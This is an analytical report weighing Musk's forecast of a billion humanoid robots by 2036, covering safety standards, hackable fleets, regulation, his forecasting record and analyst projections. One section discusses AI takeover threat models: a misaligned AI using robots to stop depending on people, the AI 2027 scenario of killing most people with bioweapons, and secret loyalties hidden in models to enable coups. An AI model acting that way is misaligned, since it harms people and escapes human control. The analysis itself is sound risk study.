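Most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) pointed out in a report on humanoids. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced. It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a parts supplier that sits on the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should appear around mid-2028.

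The draft covers only industrial workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, so it would not apply to some teleoperated humanoids. A second part will later cover how to fit the robots into particular jobs.

Home robots fall under a different standard, which is 12 years old. ISO is revising it, but Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, objects that the proposed update contains no limits, test methods or means of enforcement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). This gap matters more for Musk's prediction than the gap in the industrial standard. On the steady path to a billion, there would be only about 630,000 humanoids at the end of 2028, and factories could keep many of those behind barriers, but robots in homes would have to share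 rooms with people.

In the best-known legal case about humanoid safety, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

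Even a perfect safety record so far would be weak evidence that a billion robots would be safe. Suppose 80,000 humanoids worked for a year without seriously injuring anyone. The true rate could plausibly be as high as one serious injury per 27,000 robots a year, and at that rate a billion robots would cause about 37,000 serious injuries a year. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because trained staff watch most of today's robots. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the public might accept a good deal of harm from robots if it found them useful enough.

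### One update, many robots

Robots of the same model run nearly the same software, which the maker can update over the internet. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A similar update could crash many humanoids at once, and they might fall over.

AgiBot had 43% of shipments in early 2026. If one company made that share of a billion robots, even a cautious trial of a software update on 1% of its robots would involve 4.3 million machines. Updates also let a maker correct dangerous behavior in every robot overnight, whereas replacing a bad gearbox in each of them could take years. Shared software should therefore make everyday accidents rarer but the worst possible accident much bigger, because a faulty update could affect millions of robots at once.

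An intruder could use the same connection. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes two weaknesses in Unitree's products. One of its four-legged robots had a hidden remote-access route through a cloud service in China, and researchers later found that model on the networks of several American universities. The other weakness let someone nearby take complete control of several models, including two humanoids, and an attack using it could spread by itself from robot to robot. The Spanish security company Alias Robotics reported in September 2025 that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent data to servers in China without telling its owner. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a flaw that in 2026 exposed camera feeds and indoor maps from thousands of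 household robots.

These problems are worryingly common in cheap internet-connected products. A hijacked humanoid can do more harm than a hijacked camera because it can turn on the stove or unlock the front door. Makers already know most of the remedies. They can release updates in small stages, have the robot reject software that lacks the maker's digital signature, and set force and speed limits in a separate chip that the main computer can't change. These measures cost money, and a company selling robots at a loss to win customers has little reason to pay for them until buyers or governments insist.

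### Who commands a fleet?

An owner tells a robot what to do, but the maker chooses its software, and the AI model's supplier influences how it interprets orders. A government may be able to compel any of them. This shared control hardly matters with a few thousand robots, but it would with a billion.

On Tesla's investor call of 22 October 2025, Musk said he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it, and he worried that shareholders might oust him once he had built it. He wanted enough votes for that influence, but not so many that nobody could fire him if he went insane. Two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay award that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company. One of the award's targets is delivering a million robots.

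He was probably using "army" loosely to mean a large workforce, but his concern was about control. Owning a quarter of Tesla would help him choose the directors, who appoint the managers, who decide which employees can send out an update, though it would not entitle him to give orders to a customer's robot. If Tesla made a tenth of a billion humanoids, those employees could change the behaviour of 100 million machines, about five times the number of active soldiers in the world. Company law gives shareholders a way to remove a bad chief executive, but it was never meant to govern control over so many robots.

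### Robots and the seizure of power

Researchers who study the risks of AI worry that enough capable robots would end AI's dependence on people. Without such robots, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, needs people to run power stations, replace broken chips and deliver parts. If it harmed them, it would soon stop working. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI waits until robots can keep its economy going and then kills most people with biological weapons.

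A small group could also use robots to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who seizes a country needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots that obeyed one leader would carry out such an order. The paper warns especially about secret loyalties, which are instructions hidden in an AI model so that it serves someone other than its apparent owner. It recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties.

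There are several good replies. A household humanoid would be a poor soldier. It has no armour, and Tesla's 2022 prototype would have walked for only about four and a half hours before it needed an electrical socket, which the other side could switch off. Drones are cheaper and more dangerous. A billion robots would also belong to hundreds of millions of owners in rival countries, so no single commander could count on them all. And an AI without robots might pay or deceive people into doing its physical work, in which case robots would add less danger than the argument assumes. (This last reply is not very comforting.)

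The reply about scattered ownership is weaker than it seems, because a company that can update the robots in a million homes could control them all together. The reply about soldiers is stronger. It suggests that robots bought by armies and police forces deserve most of the attention, even if they are a tiny fraction of the total.

Timing also matters for the argument about misaligned AI. Even if each robot did the work of five people and half the robots worked in factories, humanoids on the steady path would not do half of all factory work until 2035. Chip plants and power grids would probably depend on people for longer. So for most of the decade there would be too few humanoids to make an AI independent of people, though the last two years of growth could change that quickly.

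### "Default legal"

Musk told the G20 ministers that new things "must be default legal as opposed to default illegal" (Axios, 2026). Under that principle, a company could sell a new product without waiting for permission, unless a law forbade it. This matters to his prediction because an 18-month wait for approval would take up the time needed for two doublings on the path to a billion robots.

The G20 ministers took a milder position, supporting the use of existing rules for each sector where appropriate and new regulation only for problems those rules cannot address. Anyone who wants a new rule would therefore have to show why existing ones are not enough, which Musk would presumably like. But the ministers also endorsed rules based on risk and spoke of protecting people from harm. The full text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is not binding, since it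 asks governments to apply the principles flexibly and respects each country's right to make its own policy.

The statement does not mention robots, but a machine that falls on people when they switch it off seems like the kind of new problem for which the principles permit a new rule.

Humanoids are already legal by default in most respects. American law does not generally require safety approval before a company sells a consumer product, and the regulator usually acts after someone gets hurt. Musk's complaint fits the European Union better. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, who was in the audience, considers AI guardrails inevitable.

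### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, five weeks before the US-hosted G20 meeting, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, put foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on its list of products that it will not authorise. Companies can't sell a robot with a wireless connection in the United States without that authorisation, so the listing bars most of the world's new humanoids from sale there by default. According to the FCC's notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), national security agencies had concluded that foreign governments or criminals could use such robots to spy on Americans or could take control of them remotely.

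The ban covers humanoids, robot dogs and wheeled mobile robots that weigh more than 2 kilograms, but not fixed industrial arms. It applies only to new models, so companies can keep selling those the FCC had already authorised. Foreign makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028 if they commit to moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. The FCC has granted waivers under its recent bans to non-Chinese suppliers and shut out Chinese ones, according to *FCC chair says robot import restrictions aim to boost US production* (2026). The *GUARD Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill, would have given a security agency a year to decide whether certain humanoids belonged on the list.

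The ban is oddly designed for a security measure. Sidley noted that it depends on where a robot is made and what its parts cost, not on where its software was written. An American-made robot with the same flaws as Unitree's would be legal. The FCC's rules would also have blocked security updates for older foreign robots, so the agency had to suspend those rules until at least January 2029.

The ban makes more sense as a way to build an American industry before foreign robots become common. FCC chair Brendan Carr said he did not want to find "many thousands or millions" of risky devices in the country in five years.

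It could also apply to Tesla. To count as American, a robot must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the total cost of its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts of an Optimus cost $46,000 with Chinese suppliers. At that total, foreign parts could account for at most about $16,000 now and $11,500 from 2029. Tesla might pass by making actuators itself from Chinese gears and magnets, since the test depends mainly on the origin of whole components. Otherwise it would have to pay more for American parts.

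American factories already depend on some of the foreign-made robotic devices affected by FCC restrictions. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reported that on 22 October the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip production for Intel's customers.

China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026). Tighter export controls on magnets would be one obvious way to do so. The ban does little immediate damage to Chinese makers, who sell most of their humanoids at home. In *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li says the ban removes an important future market but "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development".

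### China and the European Union

China's government promotes humanoids, but in November 2025 its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble, Fortune (2025) reported. More than 150 companies were making very similar robots, and the agency feared that these would flood the market and crowd out real research. Shipments have since grown several times over, so the warning evidently didn't slow production. Fewer, larger makers might even reach a high volume sooner.

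On 28 February 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry released the country's first system of standards for humanoids, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. More than 120 companies, institutes and users helped write it. The Henan government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes it as a framework for many individual standards, covering computing, training data, applications, and safety and ethics throughout a robot's life. Common standards for parts would help makers buy joints and hands in bulk, so the system is likely to speed up growth overall.

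Beijing has also launched a platform that gives each humanoid its own identity and tracks it from the factory to the scrapyard. *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), from the Beijing government, mentions plans for robot "ID cards". If the whole country adopted them, investigators could trace a dangerous robot to its owner, and the state would know where every robot was. Anyone checking Musk's prediction in 2036 would also have a far better count than shipment figures can provide.

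The EU regulates humanoids mainly as machines. From 20 January 2027, its Machinery Regulation will require makers to assess a robot's risks and protect its controls against tampering. An outside body will have to check some safety functions that use machine learning. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), a Serbian project page, shows that European standards bodies are adapting ISO 25785-1 for use with the regulation. Makers who follow a standard that the EU has officially recognised are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. But if ISO finishes the standard in mid-2028, makers will have to show compliance without it for about the first year and a half.

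From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to fix security flaws, normally for at least five years after sale, which is longer than many humanoids may last. The EU's AI Act has further requirements for AI that performs safety functions, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as August 2028.

### What could slow the growth?

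Paperwork of this kind is unlikely to affect a worldwide prediction much. A few months' delay in Europe holds back few robots while the total is small, and a maker that sells millions can spread the cost of testing over all of them. Clear rules may even help adoption, since an employer who now has to accept the risk of a falling robot would rather be able to cite a safety standard.

The American ban could do more harm after 2030. Robots pay for themselves much sooner where wages are high, so the ban keeps the cheapest robots out of a country where buyers have some of the strongest reasons to want them. If Europe and Japan copied the ban, Chinese makers would have to find most of their customers in poorer countries, and American makers would have to do without the cheapest parts.

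Home safety rules are the other serious obstacle, because selling a billion humanoids would probably require household buyers as well as employers. A government that required proof that a robot could not fall on a child might keep heavy two-legged models out of homes for years. Makers could build lighter robots, which would be weaker, or wheeled ones, which would be worse at climbing stairs.

A bad accident could have a larger effect than any existing rule. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. Fourteen months later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Humanoids have many makers in many countries, so one accident would be unlikely to stop them all. But if a mass hijacking or a series of deaths kept the number of robots flat for a year,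 and growth then returned to the steady path's rate, there would be about 400 million humanoids at the end of 2036 instead of a billion.

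## How reliable have Musk's forecasts been?

Musk's companies have built many of the things he said they would, but usually later than he predicted. A delay would matter a great deal for his robot prediction, because most of the robots on the steady path would arrive in the last two years.

### His forecasts for the number of humanoids

In January 2024, Musk accepted a much later date for the first billion humanoid robots than he gives now. David Holz, founder of the AI company Midjourney, had written on X that people should expect a billion humanoids on Earth in the 2040s. Musk replied, "Probably something like that, provided the foundations of civilization are stable," according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says to expect roughly 1 billion humanoid robots in 2040s*. Greek Reporter's story of 22 January 2024 dated Holz's post to the previous week.

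In October he made a far bolder forecast, telling an investment conference in Riyadh that there would be at least 10 billion humanoids by 2040 (*Bangkok Post*, *Musk: 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040*, 2024).

| When Musk said it | Number of humanoids | By when |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | perhaps more than one per person | no date |
| January 2024 | about 1 billion (agreeing with Holz) | the 2040s |
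| October 2024 | at least 10 billion | 2040 |
| January 2025 | 20 to 30 billion | no date |
| January 2026 | more than the number of people | no date |
| 18 May 2026 | at least 100 million, perhaps 1 billion | 2031 |
| 1 September 2026 | well over 1 billion | 2036 |
| 23 September 2026 | at least 1 billion | 2036 or sooner |
| 23 September 2026 | perhaps 10 billion | 2041 |

Musk now expects the first billion humanoid robots by 2036 rather than in the 2040s. However, the 2036 date, which he gave in September, is five years later than the latest date in the range he gave Forbes in May, which EconoTimes compared with the G20 speech. The May and September forecasts don't contradict each other, because in May he said only that a billion was possible.

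Most of the change in Musk's forecast came in 2024. His forecast of 10 billion robots by the start of 2040 implies a first billion in 2035 or 2036, if the number doubles every 12 to 18 months after that. His view has therefore hardly changed in two years. He has moved the date for 10 billion from 2040 to 2041, and now says "perhaps" instead of "at least".

By October 2024, Musk had already brought his predicted date forward. World shipments of humanoids have grown from about 3,000 in 2024 to more than 50,000 in 2026, which would be a fair reason for an earlier date, but most of that growth came after he made the change.

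### His forecasts for Optimus

Musk's forecasts for Tesla's own production are easier to check. At the CES technology show in January 2025, he said Tesla aimed to build several thousand Optimus robots that year, 50,000 to 100,000 in 2026, and ten times as many in 2027, according to TMTPost's *Musk: Tesla Aims to Produce Up to 100,000 Optimus Robots Next year* (2025).

Musk told investors on 29 January that Tesla's internal plan was for roughly 10,000 robots in 2025, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025). He thought Tesla would probably miss that figure but make several thousand, and he was confident that the robots would be doing useful things by December.

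| Forecast | When he made it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype in 2022 | August 2021 | Met |
| On the market in three to five years | 2022 | Open until autumn 2027 |
| More than 1,000 working at Tesla in 2025 | June 2024 | Missed |
| Several thousand built in 2025 | January 2025 | Missed; Tesla built about 1,000 at most |
| Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | January 2025 | Missed; now expected around the end of 2027 |
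| 50,000 to 100,000 built in 2026 | January 2025 | Out of reach |
| 500,000 to 1 million built in 2027 | January 2025 | Open, but very unlikely |
| No significant production until about the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Roughly right |

Tesla missed Musk's 2025 target, but reports disagree about by how much. In March, Musk told employees that he wanted at least 5,000 robots that year. By the summer Tesla had made only hundreds, according to The Information's *Inside Tesla’s Secretive Optimus Robot Program*. DIGITIMES put the total higher, at close to 1,000 by the end of May, when Tesla had parts for 1,200. Tesla then paused production because joint motors were overheating, transmissions wore out and batteries ran down too soon. According to heise's *Optimus Bot* (2025), Tesla cut its target to 2,000, and problems with the hands and forearms then made even that doubtful.

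In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not "in usage in our factories in a material way". He didn't answer when asked how many robots Tesla had. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) pointed out that his forecast a year earlier had been a short-term claim about his own company, not a guess about distant technology. That makes the miss more damaging. China's restrictions on magnet exports, which began in April 2025, are a partial excuse, but they don't explain the trouble with the hands.

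The target for 2026 is also far out of reach. In October, Schurman (2026) reported in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* that Tesla was still working towards 1,000 robots a week. Even if it had reached that rate immediately, it would have added only about 12,000 by the end of December. Tesla has published no production figures, but its total for 2026 is probably several thousand or a little more. That is roughly what Musk predicted for 2025, so on this measure his forecast was about a year too early.

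To build 500,000 robots in 2027, Tesla would have to average nearly 10,000 a week all year. Musk now expects large-scale production in roughly the last quarter of the year. Even if the Fremont line ran at its full 20,000 a week for that whole quarter, it would make only 260,000.

His forecasts became more accurate in 2026, when Tesla was preparing the production line. On 20 January he warned that because almost every part was new, early production of Optimus and the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, would be "agonizingly slow" before becoming "insanely fast". *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasted this with his earlier hope of high production in 2026. Tesla planned to start production before the end of the year, and in October it announced that it had.

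One of Musk's bolder forecasts will be easy to check. In January 2026 he said that by 2030 there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than surgeons on Earth, Fortune (2026) reported. The world has over a million surgeons. On the steady path, only about 4 million humanoids of all makes would exist at the end of 2030, so for Musk to be right, about a quarter of them would have to be Optimus robots that are great surgeons.

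### Self-driving cars

Tesla's self-driving cars are the closest comparison for Optimus. Both require Tesla to train an AI model to control a machine safely in unpredictable places, mainly from camera images. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk has made promises about autonomy for more than a decade and has fallen far behind his timelines.

Two of Musk's forecasts about self-driving Teslas did not come true. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

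On the January 2025 call, Musk acknowledged that people compared him to the boy who cried wolf, but insisted that this time the wolf was real. He promised paid rides in Austin in June with nobody in the car except the passengers, driverless Teslas in several other cities by the end of 2025, and driverless operation across the United States in 2026.

Tesla launched the Austin service in June 2025, but with only 10 to 12 cars and staff on board to supervise them. Its safety report counts miles without a monitor from 22 January 2026, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). The driverless rides Musk promised for June therefore began about seven months late. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are still in Texas and Florida, so his promise of nationwide service has failed too.

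Musk's largest miss was on the number of self-driving cars. In May 2025 he said that by the end of 2026 there would probably be "hundreds of thousands, if not over a million" Teslas driving themselves in the United States, with passengers free to sleep (AP News, *Musk vows to put hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas*, 2025). Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that the robotaxi fleet had just over 1,300 vehicles in early December 2026, which is less than 1% of 200,000, the lowest number that "hundreds of thousands" could mean.

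Tesla also has 1.74 million subscribers to a version of its self-driving software that requires the driver to pay attention. They don't count towards the forecast because they can't sleep while the car drives. Tesla expects the first customers' cars to join the robotaxi fleet in about the second quarter of 2027, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

Musk can also make Tesla's progress look better than it is. In October, responding to a chart of miles driven in Austin, he declared that the race with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from the spring. Nationally, Waymo drove 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, seven times as many as Tesla in its best week.

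Still, Tesla's driverless service is now growing fast. In July the company reported a total of just over 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By mid-October it was driving 558,000 miles in one week.

The fleet has doubled about every two and a half months since the launch. At that rate, it would reach 200,000 in mid-2028, about a year and a half after the date Musk gave. Growth will probably slow before then, but the example shows that a technology can arrive years late and then spread quickly.

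Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, and better software could make many of the newer ones driverless almost overnight. There are no millions of existing humanoids to update, so companies will still have to build the robots after the AI is good enough.

### Rockets and electric cars

Musk's successes are too large to dismiss as luck. SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in 2015 and reused one in 2017, when many people in the industry doubted that reuse would save money. It now reuses first stages routinely. Its larger rocket, the Falcon Heavy, also works, but it first flew in 2018, not in 2013 as Musk had announced in 2011. In 2017 he aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022, but SpaceX did not attempt it.

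Musk wanted Tesla to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017. The company reached that rate in the summer of 2018, about half a year late. Its deliveries grew from 103,184 cars in 2017 to 1,789,226 in 2024 (Tesla, 2025), an average of 50% a year, which is remarkably fast for a carmaker. Reaching a billion humanoids at a steady growth rate would require about 150% a year for ten years.

Tesla's longer-range forecasts for car production make a useful comparison:

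- In 2014 it planned to make 500,000 cars a year by 2020. In 2016 it brought the date forward to 2018, when it made only 254,530, and it then reached about 510,000 in 2020. The original forecast was right and the accelerated one was wrong.
- In 2020 Musk said that Tesla would probably make 20 million cars a year before 2030. It now makes fewer than 2 million, and its deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 were 2% lower than a year earlier. According to 苏, he now aims for 5 million in about 2030.

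The second forecast closely resembles his humanoid prediction. It covered about ten years and assumed that a young industry would keep growing rapidly until production was enormous. Tesla then faced stronger competition and weaker demand, which had little to do with whether its cars worked.

Musk's forecasting record is much worse for technology that doesn't yet work than for car factories, which builders already know how to put up. He objects that the media report only the times he is late. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla had finished its Shanghai factory ahead of schedule and that its factories were generally early. He has a point about what people remember, and nobody has scored all his forecasts.

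He has also met ambitious long-term targets early. His 2018 pay award set ten-year financial and market-value goals. Tesla's *2018 CEO Performance Award*, a page written to win shareholders' votes, says he met them all well before the ten years were over.

### What he stands to gain

Musk has a large financial interest in what people believe about humanoids. On 1 September 2025, exactly a year before the G20 speech, he wrote that about 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from Optimus (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Optimus robots will make up 80% of Tesla's value*). At the shareholder meeting in December 2026, he predicted that Optimus could bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*). Tesla currently reports no revenue from Optimus.

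Investors already value Tesla for products it hasn't yet sold in quantity. In late October, the stock market valued the company at about $1.25 trillion, roughly 400 times its annualized third-quarter profit.

Musk's 2025 pay award ties his wealth more directly to the robots. Shareholders approved it on 6 November 2025 by about 1.89 billion votes to 565 million, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Musk can earn 12 blocks of shares, each equal to about 1% of the company, according to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025). For each block, Tesla must reach a certain market value and meet another of 12 operational milestones, such as delivering a million robots.

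Musk would earn the first block of shares in his award if Tesla delivered a million robots and its market value reached $2 trillion. At that value, the block would be worth about $10 billion after subtracting the amount he has to pay back. He would receive the shares in 2033 at the earliest, and only if he still worked for Tesla. The whole award could be worth nearly $1 trillion if Tesla reached a market value of $8.5 trillion and met every milestone.

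Musk could meet the milestone of a million robots even if his G20 prediction of more than a billion proved far too high. But every block of the award also requires a higher market value, which depends on what investors expect. A widely believed forecast of a billion humanoids could therefore help him earn the award whether or not it came true.

Musk's financial interest in robots doesn't show that he is insincere. People who expect a huge market for robots naturally invest in them, and he has also lowered expectations when doing so didn't help Tesla's share price. In October, for example, he told investors not to expect large Optimus sales in 2027. But his interest does make his confidence weak evidence, so it is better to look at the robots and factories.

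### What lateness says about 2036

One defence of Musk's missed deadlines, that he sets them to make his staff work faster, could apply to Tesla's production targets but not to his forecast of a billion humanoids worldwide. A manager who always met staff targets would probably be setting them too low. On the January 2025 call, Musk described tenfold annual growth in Optimus production as an aspiration and said that Tesla might manage only about half that. After making the worldwide forecast, he called ten years the latest date he expected, but his record gives little support for treating any of his technology dates as the latest.

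It is harder to say how late he is likely to be. In January 2025 he expected to deliver Optimus to other companies in 17 to 23 months. He now expects it to take about 35 months from that date, or 1.5 to 2 times as long. If his ten-year forecast slipped in the same proportion, the first billion robots would arrive between 2041 and 2046, still in the 2040s, the decade he accepted in January 2024. But delays may not grow in proportion to the length of a forecast. If the robots' hands take two years longer than he expects and everything then goes to plan, the first billion would arrive in 2038.

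Even a two-year delay would make the prediction clearly wrong, because the steady path would then give about 160 million humanoids at the end of 2036. A five-year delay would give only 10 million.

The prediction covers every maker, so Tesla's delays matter less. World shipments of humanoids rose about sixfold while Tesla was missing its 2025 target, and AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026.

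Musk's record on self-driving is more relevant, because there he mainly misjudged when AI would be good enough to work without supervision. Other companies made similar promises in the 2010s and missed them too, so the problem was harder than much of the industry thought. If robots' hands or reliability also prove harder to get right than expected, that would delay every company that depends on solving those problems.

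## What do other forecasters expect?

Banks and market-research firms expect far fewer humanoid robots in 2036 than Musk does. Morgan Stanley has also forecast a billion, but for 2050. Goldman Sachs expects makers to ship about 6.5 million in 2035. If shipments were growing steadily toward Musk's figure, makers would have to ship about 240 million that year.

Forecasts for 2030 are fairly close together. TechRepublic reported that Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 shipments that year, and Reuters reported that Bank of America expects 1.2 million. IDC raised its forecast to more than 750,000 in September, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Goldman Sachs raised its forecast to 890,000, as 龙 reported in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. Omdia's newest forecast is 1.12 million in 2031, according to IT之家's *Omdia：人形机器人2031年出货量超112万台*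 (2026).

Fewer firms look further ahead. 中央社's *研調：2035年人形機器人年出貨量增至260萬台* (2026) reports Omdia's figure for 2035, and AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports the research firm Berg Insight's figure for 2040. Morgan Stanley's figure for 2035 is in *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025), and its figure for 2050 is in CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). The long-range figures from Citi, UBS and Bank of America are a year or two old.

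| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Year | Humanoids | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | August 2026 | 2030 | 500,000 | Yearly shipments |
| IDC | September 2026 | 2030 | over 750,000 | Yearly shipments |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 2030 | 890,000 | Yearly shipments |
| Bank of America | September 2026 | 2030 | 1.2 million | Yearly shipments |
| Omdia | December 2026 | 2031 | 1.12 million | Yearly shipments |
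| Omdia | January 2026, repeated in October | 2035 | 2.6 million | Yearly shipments |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 2035 | 6.5 million | Yearly shipments |
| Berg Insight | September 2026 | 2040 | 26 million | Yearly shipments |
| UBS | 2025 | 2035 | 2 million | Installed base |
| Morgan Stanley | April 2025 | 2035 | 13 million | Installed base |
| **Musk** | **September 2026** | **2036** | **over 1 billion** | **Installed base** |
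| UBS | 2025 | 2050 | 300 million | Installed base |
| Citi | late 2024 | 2050 | 648 million | Installed base |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2026 | 2050 | 1 billion | Installed base |
| Bank of America | 2025 | 2060 | 3 billion | Installed base |

If shipments grow steadily between the years for which Goldman Sachs gives figures, they will add up to about 19 million humanoids by the end of 2035. Some of those will have worn out by then, so the number in use would be close to Morgan Stanley's 13 million.

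The gap between these forecasts and Musk's grows mostly after 2030. The steady path adds 2.4 million robots in 2030, which is two to five times what the four firms expect. In 2035 it adds 37 times as many as Goldman Sachs expects. Goldman's figures imply that shipments will grow about 86% a year until 2030 and 49% a year after that, while Musk's prediction requires about 150% a year throughout. His May forecast of at least 100 million humanoids in five years is even further from the others, since Goldman's figures imply only about 3 million by the end of 2031.

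Omdia's two forecasts don't fit together well. It expects shipments to double every year until 2031, but growth would then have to drop immediately to 23% a year for shipments to reach 2.6 million in 2035. The most likely explanation is that the 2035 figure is out of date. Omdia had published it by January, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026).

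Two published figures don't support Musk's date, though they seem to. The Christian Post's *Over 1 billion humanoid robots could be in use by 2035* attributes its number to Morgan Stanley, but Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) gives the year as 2050. Citi has forecast 1.3 billion "AI robots" by 2035, a category that includes robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars.

### Bank of America's growth rate, continued to 2036

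Bank of America has the highest forecast for 2030, so it is the most favourable one to extend. It expects shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, or about 1.9-fold a year. The table continues that rate for another six years, which is an extrapolation and not the bank's forecast.

| Year | Shipments at Bank of America's growth rate | Total shipped since the start of 2026 | Robots added that year on the steady path |
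|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 2032 | 4.4 million | 9 million | 15 million |
| 2034 | 16 million | 33 million | 95 million |
| 2036 | 58 million | 122 million | 602 million |

Makers would have shipped about 120 million humanoids by the end of 2036, roughly an eighth of what Musk predicted. If each robot lasted four years, about 113 million would still be in use. The total would pass a billion in 2040.

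Even this is generous, because it assumes that growth doesn't slow at all in ten years. If Bank of America's forecast for 2030 came true, the number of robots in use would have to grow 2.7-fold in each of the following six years for Musk to be right, so growth would have to speed up just as the industry became large.

### Forecasts that were too low

Analysts have underestimated humanoid shipments so far. In July 2024, Omdia (2024) expected them to exceed 10,000 a year by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. Omdia itself counted more than 10,000 in 2025, two years ahead of its forecast, and Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, more than four years ahead.

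Goldman Sachs has revised its forecast for 2035 even more. Its analysts first thought a market of $6 billion was achievable in 10 to 15 years. Goldman Sachs' *Humanoid Robots* also described a "blue-sky" case of up to $154 billion by 2035, if makers completely overcame the problems of design, technology, price and public acceptance. Goldman Sachs (2024) then raised the main forecast for 2035 to $38 billion and quadrupled the expected number of robots to 1.4 million. The latest forecast is 6.5 million robots and a market of $138 billion, which is close to the earlier blue-sky case.

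Other firms made large revisions within months:

- IDC raised its 2030 forecast by about half between April and September. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reported that its reasons were growing production capacity, a wider range of uses, and the first sales of small humanoids to households.
- When Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China for the second time in June, from 28,000 to 50,000, it also raised its forecast for China in 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000, according to Chen (2026), in *China’s robot rush*.

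Morgan Stanley's June revision raised the starting point of its forecast but barely changed the growth rate. The old figures implied growth of 75% a year in China between 2026 and 2030, and the new ones imply 73%. Goldman Sachs now expects faster growth than it did before. It raised its forecast for 2026 by about half, from 51,000 to 75,000, and more than tripled its forecast for 2030.

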